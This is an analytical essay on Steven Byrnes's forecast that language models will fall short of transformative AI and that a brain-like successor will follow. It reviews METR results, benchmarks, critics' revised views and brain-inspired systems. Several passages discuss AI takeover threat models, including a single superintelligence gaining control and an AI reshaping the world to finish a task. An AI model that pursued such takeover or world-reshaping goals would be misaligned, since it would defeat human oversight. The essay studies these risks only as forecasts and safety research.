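METR looked at models' research ideas more directly in July 2026, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of progress by people and by AI agents. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail.

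METR then let six models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would gain roughly 4%. The agents were more competitive with people on small budgets. METR calls the spending level at which people become better value the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that many were not very original.

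These models are older than those behind the autumn's mathematical results, and the human estimate is rough. But Byrnes would expect the pattern of easy early gains followed by a shortage of good ideas. The pattern also resembles METR's finding that models designed no evaluations its staff could use.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement separately from the ability to carry out research. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, then compared the answers with experts' choices. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

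In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two scored close to chance and one below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% need not mean that a model's judgement is worse than choosing at random. But the models showed no sign of improving on this test, even though they had improved greatly at mathematics and programming. The test measures agreement with experts' opinions about which research will turn out well, not whether it does. It would therefore miss a model with unusual but better taste, such as one that preferred to look for a counterexample when everyone else was looking for a proof.

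Weak judgement may matter less in AI development than in most research, because experiments can often check ideas the way a proof checker checks proofs. A company that can test a thousand mediocre ideas overnight needs only a few of them to work. This should help most with small improvements to existing models, which show up quickly on benchmarks. A brain-like algorithm might be much harder to find this way. Byrnes expects such a system to look unimpressive for most of its training, so an automated search that kept only ideas with early gains could test the right algorithm and discard it.

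## How the proponents changed their views

Byrnes kept his forecast about language models from 2023 to 2026, but he stopped using the word "plateau", admitted that the models' abilities would have surprised him, and shifted his research from neuroscience towards reward functions. Some people who share parts of his view revised their views more. Seth Herd, for example, now thinks language models have overtaken brain-inspired approaches.

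### A change of mind before GPT-4

Byrnes became a sceptic because of neuroscience, not because of any failure by a language model. He began blogging about AI safety in 2019, just after OpenAI released GPT-2, and wrote a couple of posts about what would happen if a later GPT became dangerous. He recalled in the comments on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he had no strong feeling at the time about whether one would. After he began studying the brain, in which reinforcement learning is far more central than in language models, he came to believe that AI could not become dangerous without it.

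In April 2023, after GPT-4's release, Byrnes still held his theoretical objections strongly, but he had become less sure that they ruled out a takeover by language models. He has said much the same since. In February 2026 he told Liron that he thought language models could not wipe out humans and run the world by themselves. That June he said he would bet against a takeover by language models that were not superintelligent, but that it was hard to be sure.

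This doubt had a small effect on his advice. When commenters in 2023 discussed pausing the training of larger models, he listed the possibility that he was wrong about the plateau among the reasons to pause. On balance, he still guessed that a pause would speed up work on new algorithms, the kind of progress he feared most.

In the same discussion, he grouped language models that help with coding and research with PyTorch and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. He made nearly the same comparison in June 2026, when the software was much more capable and many programmers were handing whole tasks to agents.

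The commenter who had expected networks like those of 2015 to reach AGI called GPT-4 "something of an update", because it did better at practical tasks than they had expected but also took OpenAI longer to train and refine than they had expected. Neither theory had to change after GPT-4, which suggests that the model was a poor test of either.

### Reasoning models and the review of December 2025

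In 2023 Byrnes said that language models had succeeded largely because their developers gave up on reinforcement learning. That description became outdated in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes had called reinforcement learning necessary, so its use could have made him less confident that language models would fall short, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he listed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) among the things that would not be enough.

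This is because he still thinks language models get their abilities mainly from imitation, a view he repeated in the interview with Liron. Liron's outline of the conversation describes RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for their results. On this view, reinforcement learning has become more useful to language models but is still not central to them.

Byrnes has not said how much reinforcement learning would be enough to make it central to training. In June 2026, one commenter guessed that it used about 20% of the computing power for training current models, and imagined a future in which it used 80% or 95%. Judged by computing power, imitation would clearly no longer be central in that future.

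In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes counted each doubling of the probability of success as one bit. By that measure, imitation would almost always account for most of the bits. In his example of a hard theorem, pretraining supplies 156 bits and brings the model close enough to a proof that later training can add at most about 10 more, even if the model ends up succeeding every time. Pretraining would therefore account for at least 94% of the total, however much RLVR the developers used. Its share could be lower on problems where pretraining leaves the model with almost no chance, and a change in the source of the model's abilities would show up on those problems.

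In the December 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gave a diplomatic and an undiplomatic reason for his choice of research. The diplomatic reason was that nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and far fewer are preparing for the brain-like kind. The undiplomatic reason was his guess that language models would plateau before reaching AGI as he defines it, though he granted that they "haven't plateaued yet." He expected "ever-more-amazing tools" but no new intelligent species that could run the world by itself.

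He was joking at his own expense, and he labelled this part of the review as mostly copied from the year before, so the line may date from 2024. It is still awkward for him, because someone who says progress hasn't plateaued yet seems to be waiting for it to stop.

The diplomatic reason also makes Byrnes's research plan a poor guide to his confidence. Someone who gave brain-like AGI only a one-in-five chance of coming first could accept that reason and do the same work. Byrnes's plan for both 2025 and 2026 was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that it has no solution. He could have kept that plan even if language models had made him much less confident in his forecast.

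His research did change in 2025, for reasons unrelated to language models. He had just published a theory of how human social instincts might work in the brain, felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, and began applying what he knew to the design of reward functions. He also dropped a planned post about a world with many competing AGIs. By the time he got to it, he had written *Foom & Doom 1* and become more convinced that a single superintelligence would end up in control.

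His own use of language models had grown a little. In 2023 he used GPT-4 only for copy-editing. By the end of 2025 he was showing nearly every finished draft to a language model and asking it to look for mistakes, unexplained jargon and things to cut. He wrote that most of the advice was still bad, but some was useful. He also used the models to write short programs and to find the names of things he could only describe. He did not use them to think through new research. This is consistent with his theory, but one researcher's habits are weak evidence for it.

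### Surprise in February 2026

By the time of the interview, Liron had spent a couple of weeks working with Claude Code and had changed his mind about several things. He had expected language models to run into a stronger barrier somewhere below human ability, but now thought they were on course to overtake the brain. Although he had been a software engineer all his career, he now hardly looked at his own code, because it was quicker to dictate a request and let the agent work out what he had been thinking a year earlier.

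When asked whether it was surprising that models could already do tasks lasting several hours, Byrnes replied that he had never had a strong view, but supposed that, if forced to guess, he would have guessed they could do less. He then repeated his usual view that models do worse the further a task is from their training data.

This is the nearest he has come to saying that he underestimated language models. The admission is limited, because he had made no forecast about the length of tasks they could complete and his theory implied nothing definite about it. But his theory probably shaped his unstated guess to some extent, and that guess would have been too low. And if success at long software tasks does not count against his theory because he never predicted failure, then failure would not have counted in its favour.

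Byrnes had not installed a coding agent. He said he believed the reports of people who used them, but was no expert on what AI could do and probably knew quite a bit less than Liron. In 2023, he had also found it more useful to watch what other people did with GPT-4 than to experiment with it himself. His limited use of the models matters little to his argument about what fixed weights can learn, but it matters more to his statement that models struggle with novel work. That statement depends on observation, and someone who seldom gives the models hard work will be slow to correct it.

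Liron had also become slightly less afraid of AI. He used to think that an AI given any task, even making coffee, might try to reshape the world to do it well. But Claude Code did what he asked, then stopped and waited. He regarded his reduced fear as a real change in outlook, though he did not expect AI to stay obedient forever.

Byrnes did not adopt his view on this either. When pressed for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, he reluctantly said 90%. Two months earlier, he had answered the same question with a joke. He expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI with a quite different disposition, so the good behaviour of today's models hardly reassures him. He likewise treats their growing abilities as facts about a technology that he expects something else to replace.

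### Withdrawing "plateau"

Byrnes told Liron that "plateau" had never been the right term, because it implies that models stop improving in every respect. Four months later, in June 2026, he added a note to the top of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word, which he called "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking".

The note compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17 from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16 from 2023. Chess engines show no sign of levelling off, but they will not take over the world. He wrote that he should have said that language models may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep them from becoming transformative AI. He still found the word "plateau" defensible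 in one sense, since a chess engine would plateau at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

The comparison makes his meaning clear, but it favours his argument too much. A chess engine's design obviously prevents it from ever answering a question about football, because it accepts only chess positions as input. A language model's design places no such obvious limit on further abilities. Language models, unlike Stockfish, have also gained abilities that sceptics once put in the other half of the test. In 2022 Byrnes found flexible planning mostly or totally absent from popular machine-learning algorithms, but by 2026 language models could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan a way to win it.

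He announced the note together with several changes to his older writing about the brain, including new explanations of model-based reinforcement learning and of how rewards shape what a person wants. One change concerned his 2023 claim that how good or bad a thought seems is roughly the sum of how good or bad its parts seem. He knew of apparent counterexamples, such as "avoiding traffic", which is an attractive thought even though traffic is unpleasant, but he kept the claim for anatomical and algorithmic reasons. Three years later, after criticism from a reader named Rif A. Saurous, he worked out a better account of why the examples did not refute it.

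He similarly kept his claim about language models but fixed how he had worded it. This is reasonable for a theory with several sources of support, but it also means that when he meets an awkward example, he tends to change his explanations before his conclusions.

In June 2026 he also kept his June 2025 estimate that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, adding that it might take less or more. Read literally, this moved the range from 2030–2050 to 2031–2051, as though a year of progress had brought brain-like AGI no closer. He explained that his estimate assumes business as usual because he expects language models to help researchers only as ordinary software does. He thinks they are worse than people at the kind of research that would invent a new paradigm, and always will be. If he is wrong about that, his estimate is probably too late.

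### The rest of 2026

In July Byrnes published *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, whose title restates a fear he has had for years. In August he published *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, on a less typical subject for him. He had told Liron in February that he worked on language models much less than most people in AI safety, and in June he said that he skimmed research on aligning them just enough to know what he didn't know. The August post is a sign that he was giving language models more attention, though one short post does not amount to a new research plan.

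Autumn 2026 brought the results in mathematics and computer science closest to the original work Byrnes doubts language models can do. On 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes published the new edition of *My AGI safety research*. He wrote that his main threat model had not changed since 2019. He still describes the brain's learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful, in exactly the words he used the previous December. The opening now refers readers to *Foom & Doom 1* for the argument.

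He labelled this passage as copied from the year before with minor updates. Copying a sentence shows that he saw no need to change it, but it is weaker evidence of how seriously he weighed the autumn's discoveries than a newly written defence would be.

Byrnes has apparently worried about brain-like AGI since 2019, but by his own account he had no firm opinion then on whether a future GPT could become dangerous. His doubts about that therefore came later.

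### What counts as a language model

After Byrnes withdrew "plateau" in June 2026, a commenter complained that his use of "language models" was also unclear. It could mean models trained mainly on text, or models also trained on huge numbers of varied reinforcement learning tasks. The commenter said that nobody serious expected the first kind to reach AGI, so it was strange to focus on it, and that people usually expected companies to start with a pretrained model and add far more reinforcement learning. The commenter also had in mind tasks that require long stretches of conceptual reasoning, which they thought most optimists about language models were overlooking.

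Byrnes answered that they mostly agreed on terminology. He wrote that anyone who talks in 2026 about future progress in language models obviously means more and better RLVR, along with more data, larger models and longer thinking. He disagreed about the outcome because he did not believe that any amount of RLVR would produce a language model that could take over the world. He was confident that other critics of language models, such as Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus, would say the same.

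The ambiguity was there from the beginning. One of the first comments on the 2023 post separated several claims that a sceptic might be making:

- The current kind of language model will never reach AGI by growing larger.
- A transformer trained to predict text will never reach AGI, though one trained for another objective might.
- A language model built as a transformer will never reach AGI, though one with another architecture might.

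Heavy use of RLVR makes the difference between these claims important. A model that is first trained to predict text, but gets most of its training from rewards, has been trained at least partly for a different objective. If it reached AGI, that would disprove the claim about transformers but not necessarily the claim about predicting text.

Byrnes's broader use of "language model" mostly makes his forecast easier to prove wrong, although it could look like a way to protect it. It commits him to predicting that more systems will fail. He can no longer call a successful model trained with RLVR a new kind of AI and claim that he was right about the old kind, as his early-2023 meaning would have allowed. His forecast probably covered such models even in 2023, because he also put low weight then on category C, the broad group of systems that involve or resemble a language model.

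People will dispute what counts as a language model if engineers connect a pretrained one to a program that keeps updating weights and the combination transforms the world. People would still call it a language model because the same companies would release it under the same product names. Byrnes could argue, with some justification, that the added program supplied what language models lacked. He foresaw this kind of dispute over words in 2022, and he could prevent it now by specifying which additions would put a system outside his forecast.

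### Did the claim move out of reach?

Critics can make a more serious charge than bad wording, namely that Byrnes predicted language models would stop improving and, when they kept improving, said he had meant something that no amount of improvement could refute.

His defence is that the 2023 post was always about transformative AI, which was a high standard. To show that transformative AI must be possible, he described brain-like programs as clever as any human, running 100 times as fast, with trillions of copies controlling trillions of robot bodies. This was an example, not a definition, but it made clear that he meant something more capable than a very good programming assistant.

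The wording of the standard has varied since then, as has the confidence he attached to it.

| Date | What language models will not become | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Transformative AI | "Pretty low weight" on the possibility that they will |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | "Not ever", but "I could be wrong" |
| December 2025 | AGI by his definition, able to run the world by itself | "Hard to be certain, but I'm guessing" |
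| February 2026 | As powerful as the human brain in every respect | "Not ever" |
| June 2026 | Transformative AI | "Definitely", in describing his school of thought |

These standards differ. A language model might change the world radically without being superintelligent, which would refute the statements from 2023 and June 2026 but not the one from June 2025. His claim to Liron in February is the hardest to refute, because a model could run most of the economy and still be worse than people at something. If he had stopped there, the charge would be fair, since a sceptic can nearly always find one thing that a machine does badly. But in the June 2026 note he says that the missing abilities are important enough to prevent transformative AI, which restores the 2023 standard.

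The defence succeeds on the main claim but does not cover everything Byrnes said. His 2023 footnote about a plateau arriving soon implied a slowdown, and in the December 2025 review he was still joking that the plateau would come any day. Yet in the same review he predicted ever more amazing tools, so he seems to have held both expectations without separating them. The expectation of a slowdown was wrong. He partly admits this when he apologises for sloppy thinking, but in the note he presents the problem mainly as a poor choice of word and never says that he wrongly expected progress to slow.

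Byrnes's rewording also made the forecast harder to check. People could at least test the prediction of a "plateau" by watching whether scores kept rising. The reworded forecast is that language models will always lack certain important abilities, which the note does not list. Byrnes has named some elsewhere, including founding a large company without human help, building a new science over many years, and inventing a new paradigm in AI. The claim can still be tested, since a language model could visibly do any of these. But most of them are near the top of human achievement, and he has said little about which lesser achievements should make him doubt the forecast.

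### Herd's revisions

Herd began with much the same neuroscience as Byrnes but reached a different forecast. He spent 23 years in Randall O'Reilly's laboratory and has thought since 2004 that brain-like AGI might arrive in his lifetime. In 2026 he gave a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over the world would be an improved language model. He expects developers to add three things that people have and current models mostly lack: lasting memory, the ability to notice their own uncertainty and errors, and executive function (managing plans and directing one's own thoughts). He calls such a system loosely brain-like, but its learning algorithm need not work like the brain's, so it would count against Byrnes's bet.

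Herd's research on thinking helps to explain why he expects this to work. The brain runs vast numbers of neurons in parallel, yet people reason about roughly one thing at a time. In the theory he worked on, the neurons that represent a thought tire with use, which lets related neurons take over and produce the next thought. Other brain systems learn to choose among possible next thoughts, much as they do among movements. Herd thinks a language model that writes out a chain of reasoning follows the same basic strategy, so whatever helps people manage long chains of thought might help language models too.

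Herd takes a similar lesson from memory. People avoid overwriting what they know by storing new experiences quickly in a separate system, centred on the hippocampus, and replaying the important ones until the rest of the brain absorbs them. An engineer could imitate this with notes and occasional fine-tuning. Byrnes would object that even a faithful copy of this process needs the cortex's learning algorithm to absorb the experiences. Herd apparently thinks that existing training methods are close enough.

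Herd has been more explicit than Byrnes about his mistakes. In 2023 he expected that programmers would soon get powerful agents by adding memory and prompts to a language model, as they had tried to do with AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 set its own tasks. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events, because systems like AutoGPT did not become useful quickly. He still thinks he was right about which abilities were missing and about the importance of step-by-step reasoning. Because he had expected too much of language models too soon, correcting his mistake did not require him to think better of them.

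He also changed his mind about secrecy. Like Byrnes, he had withheld some of his ideas about how the brain thinks because he feared they would help someone build brain-like AGI. He no longer believes they would, because language models are now so far ahead of brain-inspired methods, and he has begun to describe the ideas publicly. He has not dismissed Byrnes's scenario, and says brain-like AGI could still overtake language models if those models' limitations prove serious enough.

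### Sceptics who expect a smaller fix

The most direct admission of poor forecasting comes from a researcher outside the brain-like camp, who had suggested using imitation to tune a system with changing weights. In 2026, the researcher still doubted that context windows alone were enough, but said that relying on this doubt had made their predictions worse. They now weakly favored betting on modest changes, such as occasional fine-tuning or training a model on its own reasoning.

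This researcher changed their view of what it would take to overcome fixed weights, which both they and Byrnes consider a serious limitation. Byrnes infers that the next kind of AI will need a new learning algorithm, but the researcher now leans towards thinking that developers can get around the limitation with methods they mostly have. In reply, Byrnes asked how the weights in such a system would change. The researcher thought that a model might learn to make the updates itself, or that sufficiently rich internal activations might be enough, but doubted that ordinary text in the context window would be.

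Two commenters on the June 2026 discussion had reached a similar position in different ways. One agreed with Byrnes's description of current language models as research aids but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI, which companies might follow within several years. The other also doubted that more reinforcement learning would take language models to AGI, and thought at least one major breakthrough was still missing. This commenter referred to the breakthrough only by nonsense words, for the same reason that Byrnes keeps some of his ideas private, and feared that researchers would find it quickly. Anthropic's Fable already seemed to them superhuman in some important ways but deeply weak in others, and they thought a model without those weaknesses would be a weak superintelligence.

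## Which evidence should change confidence in the bet

Byrnes, Herd and their critics have mostly seen the same results but drawn different conclusions, partly because the paradigm bet combines several claims. Evidence against one claim may not affect the others.

### Five claims that can fail separately

Counting Byrnes's views on speed and on safety research, there are five:

- Language models have a lasting weakness, such as an inability to build many new concepts on top of one another.
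- This weakness will keep them from becoming transformative AI.
- A brain-like algorithm will come next.
- That algorithm will need little computing power, and little research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence.
- Safety research on brain-like AGI is worth doing now.

The weakness could last without mattering much, because a language model that could never found a new science might still do most of the work of improving AI. A commenter on *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post by another believer in a new paradigm, writes that language models work perhaps 100 times as fast as people but acquire deep new skills only when a new model comes out, every few weeks or months. The commenter therefore expects that they could automate their own improvement, but slowly.

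Language models could also fall short and be replaced by something that isn't brain-like. Yann LeCun expects a successor that still uses deep learning, and Gary Marcus expects one that combines deep learning with something else. When a language model fails at a task, that supports LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes about equally. Evidence for a brain-like successor has to come from other sources, mainly neuroscience and attempts to build one.

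If a brain-like algorithm did arrive, it might follow decades of expensive, publicly visible work. Byrnes would then be right about the algorithm but wrong about how suddenly it would appear.

Each of the first four claims builds on the ones before it, so confidence falls down the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 60% chance that the lasting weakness exists, a 70% chance that it would block transformative AI if it exists, a 70% chance that there would be a brain-like successor if it does block it, and a 50% chance that this successor would be cheap and quick to develop. Their confidence in the paradigm bet should be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%, and in the whole sudden scenario about 15%, even though they consider each step at least as likely as not.

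### How far a surprise should move someone

The usual way to work out how much a result should change someone's mind is to ask how likely the result was if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2023 is 60% confident of a claim about language models, which makes the odds 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The evidence is the large gains in reasoning and long tasks over the next three years.

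If language models will soon stall, large gains are very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 5%. If they won't, the chance might be 80%. Large gains are therefore 16 times as likely if the claim of a stall is false, so observing them would lower the odds that it is true from 1.5 to 0.094, and confidence in it from 60% to about 9%.

The claim that language models will always lack one important ability implies much less about their other abilities. Large gains in those other abilities might have a 50% chance if the claim is true and the same 80% chance if it is false. Seeing such gains would then lower confidence in the claim only from 60% to about 48%, because they are 1.6 times as likely if the claim is false.

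The claim about one lasting weakness loses less confidence if the gains arrive, but it also gains less if they never do. The chances of no gains were 95% if the stall claim is true and 20% if it is false, so their absence would raise confidence in a stall from 60% to 88%. For the claim about one lasting weakness, the chances were 50% and 20%, and confidence would rise only to 79%. Byrnes can fairly say that his main claim survived three years of rapid progress, but he earns little credit for its survival because it predicted little about that progress.

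Byrnes's 2023 footnote about language models that "plateau soon" was close to a claim that progress would stall, and anyone who believed it should have dropped it. His main claim was that language models had a lasting weakness. *A Bear Case* falls somewhere between the two, since it predicted continued progress, but with steep diminishing returns and in areas less and less related to general intelligence.

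The ratio for Byrnes's main claim is probably above 1, because he told Liron that he would have guessed models could do less than they can. Small ratios also multiply. Six independent surprises, each 1.6 times as likely if the claim is false, would lower confidence in it slightly more than one surprise with a ratio of 16. But the results of 2025 and 2026 are not independent. Better planning, longer time horizons and success at unfamiliar games all owe a lot to the same advances in training, so counting each as separate evidence against Byrnes's claim would lower confidence too much. The mathematical discoveries are a partly separate surprise, because sceptics had often said language models would not do original research.

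### How new would the new paradigm be?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that doubts about language models don't justify the common conclusion that AGI must be far off. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how new it would have to be.

Alexander arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the recent ancestor of all chatbots, from 2017. If AGI is not a language model, it will still branch off somewhere on this tree, and he thinks the branch will probably be recent. He expects AGI to use deep learning, which seems to him a reasonable way to run something like the brain's learning on computers.

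He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years, and the next one as big as deep learning about sixteen. His estimates match a simple formula. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

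t / (T + t)

The chance reaches 25% after three years if T = 9, and after a little over five if T = 16. So even a change as large as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving before about 2031, which is around when many believers in language models expect AGI.

The result depends heavily on where the branch is. Byrnes's favoured kind of AGI would not be a deep network, which puts the branch before 2010. If it goes back to 1967, the same formula takes about 20 years to reach 25%. The rule is also crude, because it uses one number and ignores everything else known about the field. Alexander's own list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, then seven years between deep learning and the transformer. He treats his estimates as upper limits because the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI will soon add to it.

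A new paradigm might also take years to become useful, as ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have, so they could quickly train a model the size of a human brain with whatever method came next. A commenter on *beliefs and position mid 2026* likewise thinks data centres built with money from language models have made every alternative more dangerous, because anyone who finds a better method can now scale it up very fast.

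Alexander's last argument is about incentives. While larger language models keep getting better, the leading laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. If progress stopped, he argues, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and one would work. Progress would then resume from where language models had left off, at about the old rate. So he thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models reach AGI.

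### Why Byrnes expects a larger break

Byrnes agrees with Alexander that a new paradigm is no reason to relax, and wrote his 2023 post to make that point. But Alexander expects the new paradigm to take over from language models at the level they have reached, while Byrnes expects it to start from nothing, look useless for most of its development, and then pass language models very quickly.

Byrnes's reasons come mostly from *Foom & Doom 1*, which appeared a year before Alexander's post. One is that people need little preparation for new kinds of work. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research project. Economists expect people to do the research that brings AI into each new industry, and most believers in language models expect AI to do it. Byrnes expects no such research to be needed, because a single design would work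 things out in each job as people do. That would be a very different product from today's models, but the difference is little evidence of how engineers will get there, since they could approach it in small steps.

He also denies that existing trends are any evidence about how a new method would perform. A 2020 study of scaling compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network they replaced, and found that the two improved along different curves as they grew. This is a fair objection to Alexander's expectation that progress would resume at the same rate.

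He concedes that there are few historical examples of the kind of break he expects. Technologies that could make a lot of money rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier.

In February 2026, Byrnes added an argument from the history of language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, leaving aside the transformer and the right settings for it. He thinks many people are mostly wrong to believe that a long series of small discoveries has made training thousands of times more efficient. If they were right, a brain-like algorithm might need a similar series of discoveries, and it would arrive gradually.

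Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. The data factor would not apply to a brain-like system, because it would not depend on human text. Such a system would also need so little computing power that researchers could test each idea quickly.

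The breakdown is his guess, and he says he has no experience training language models. But *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT FutureTech paper he relies on, reports experiments that support part of it. Most of the innovations tested gave small improvements that together amounted to less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from a few changes whose benefits grow with computing power.

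This finding only partly supports Byrnes's case. It fits his view that a few big ideas matter more than thousands of small ones. But if the biggest ideas help mainly at large scale, the companies with the largest clusters will gain the most from the next one, and a system trained on a single gaming card is less likely to win.

*beliefs and position mid 2026* argues that transformers will not become transformative AI, mainly because they need far more data than people do. But its author knows of no evidence that brains need fewer parameters than a good transformer to reach the same ability. If they don't, a new algorithm might train much faster than a language model and end up only somewhat more capable, a possibility that neither Alexander nor Byrnes discusses in these posts. The author also gives a 50% chance that transformers will find the better architecture by 2030, having become more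 optimistic about their help as they improved. So even among people who expect a new paradigm, Byrnes's comparison of language models with ordinary research software is a minority view.

On balance, Alexander has the better case that a needed breakthrough could come soon, and that doubting language models is a poor reason to expect decades of safety. His claim that progress would continue at the same rate is much weaker, because he bases it on a few past transitions within one family of methods. Byrnes has shown that a sudden break is possible, but his belief that it is likely still depends on his private view of how the cortex works.

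### What brain-inspired programs can do so far

Progress in brain-like algorithms ought to be the most direct evidence about what comes next, but it is hard to interpret. Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive for a long time, so poor results from today's programs hardly count against his view. Good results would make a brain-like successor more likely, but if they came gradually, over a decade of steadily better products, they would count against his prediction that the last stage of progress will be sudden.

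The Thousand Brains Project, which develops Jeff Hawkins's ideas, is the programme most closely tied to theories of the cortex. Its system, Monty, copies the cortical column, a small unit that repeats across the cortex and that Hawkins believes can learn whole objects by itself. Monty moves a small sensor over a simulated object, records what it finds at each point in a three-dimensional map, and compares new sensations with its stored maps. If an object could be either a mug or a soup can, Monty works out where the handle would be and moves the sensor there.

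Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects. After seeing each object from only one side, Monty correctly named about 50% of them in new positions, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views, Monty's accuracy was 88%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images named the objects about as well but was much worse at judging their orientation. Monty also did well when it learned the objects one at a time, because each new observation changes only a small part of what it has stored.

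Monty does learn continually, with lasting changes and little forgetting. But its designers gave it three-dimensional maps from the start, which probably explains much of its advantage on a task about shapes. Hawkins's theory holds that people use similar maps for mathematics and politics. Experiments with Monty have not tested that part of the theory, and a brain-like route to AGI depends on something like it. Leadholm and colleagues also left reinforcement learning for later, whereas Byrnes puts reward at the centre of his account.

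The project has since moved in small steps. The Thousand Brains Project's quarterly review *2026/04* (2026) lists a working prototype in a physics simulator and better models of objects made of parts. At the question session recorded in the project's *2025/12* (2025), people were still asking how Monty would extend to planning and abstract thought, and whether it would work at a larger scale.

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, starts from a different theory of the brain called active inference, in which an agent keeps a model of the world and acts both to achieve its goals and to reduce its uncertainty. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that divides a video game's screen into objects, sorts them into types, and learns a small set of motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing. When something doesn't fit its existing categories, the program adds a new one, and it occasionally merges categories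 it doesn't need. It does not learn by gradually adjusting weights, as deep networks do.

AXIOM learned ten simple games within 10,000 moves each and matched or beat two strong deep-learning programs, DreamerV3 and BBF. Its developers designed the games for this test, and the plain coloured shapes moving in smooth paths fit the assumptions built into AXIOM. They had not yet tried it on the complicated control problems that researchers normally use.

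VERSES has also applied active inference to robots. Robotics 24/7's *VERSES unveils robotics architecture that works without model pre-training* reports that the company's system succeeded 66.5% of the time at tidying a room, preparing groceries and setting a table, compared with 54.7% for the best earlier system, which took 1.3 billion training steps. If the system performs as well in other homes and on other tasks, the results are good evidence that built-in knowledge can replace a great deal of training, but weaker evidence for a general learning algorithm, which would have to acquire that knowledge itself.

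VERSES describes AXIOM's games as directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 looked like a promising test on which a rival method could beat language models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts and found that the models often identified the immediate effect of a move but misinterpreted how it fit into the game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test. Anyone who had expected ARC-AGI-3 to expose a lasting weakness in language models would have had to abandon that view within six months.

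Other researchers add parts of the brain's design to existing models, which is the kind of small step Alexander has in mind. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) surveys several cases. One is HippoRAG, which models a language model's external memory on the hippocampus and cortex. It finds answers that depend on several documents faster and more accurately than methods that search repeatedly. *NeuroVLA* (2026) controls a robot with a vision-language model for choosing actions, a part modelled on the cerebellum for correcting movements, and a part modelled on the spinal cord for producing them. The paper argues that engineers should not expect good movement to emerge from larger language models alone. Byrnes could welcome that diagnosis, but the paper's remedy is to add to the language model, not replace it.

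The largest commitment comes from Astera, a research organisation, and has not yet produced results. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promises over $1 billion in the next decade for work on the brain and on AGI modelled on it. Dileep George, who left Google DeepMind to lead the AGI work, will look for systems that plan over long periods and learn continuously and from few examples. Byrnes says language models lack almost exactly these abilities.

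Byrnes has reason to find the announcement alarming. McCaleb describes brain-inspired systems as more naturally aligned with how people think and plans to publish the work openly. Byrnes complained in *Foom & Doom 1* that nearly everyone doing the research he considers most dangerous presents it as a contribution to safety, and he thinks they sincerely believe it.

These programs show that methods other than deep learning can learn quickly from little data in small worlds that suit them. We would expect roughly the same results whether or not a brain-like algorithm is on its way to AGI, so they should barely change anyone's confidence in the bet. A single program that learned about household objects and then learned language without a redesign would be much stronger evidence.

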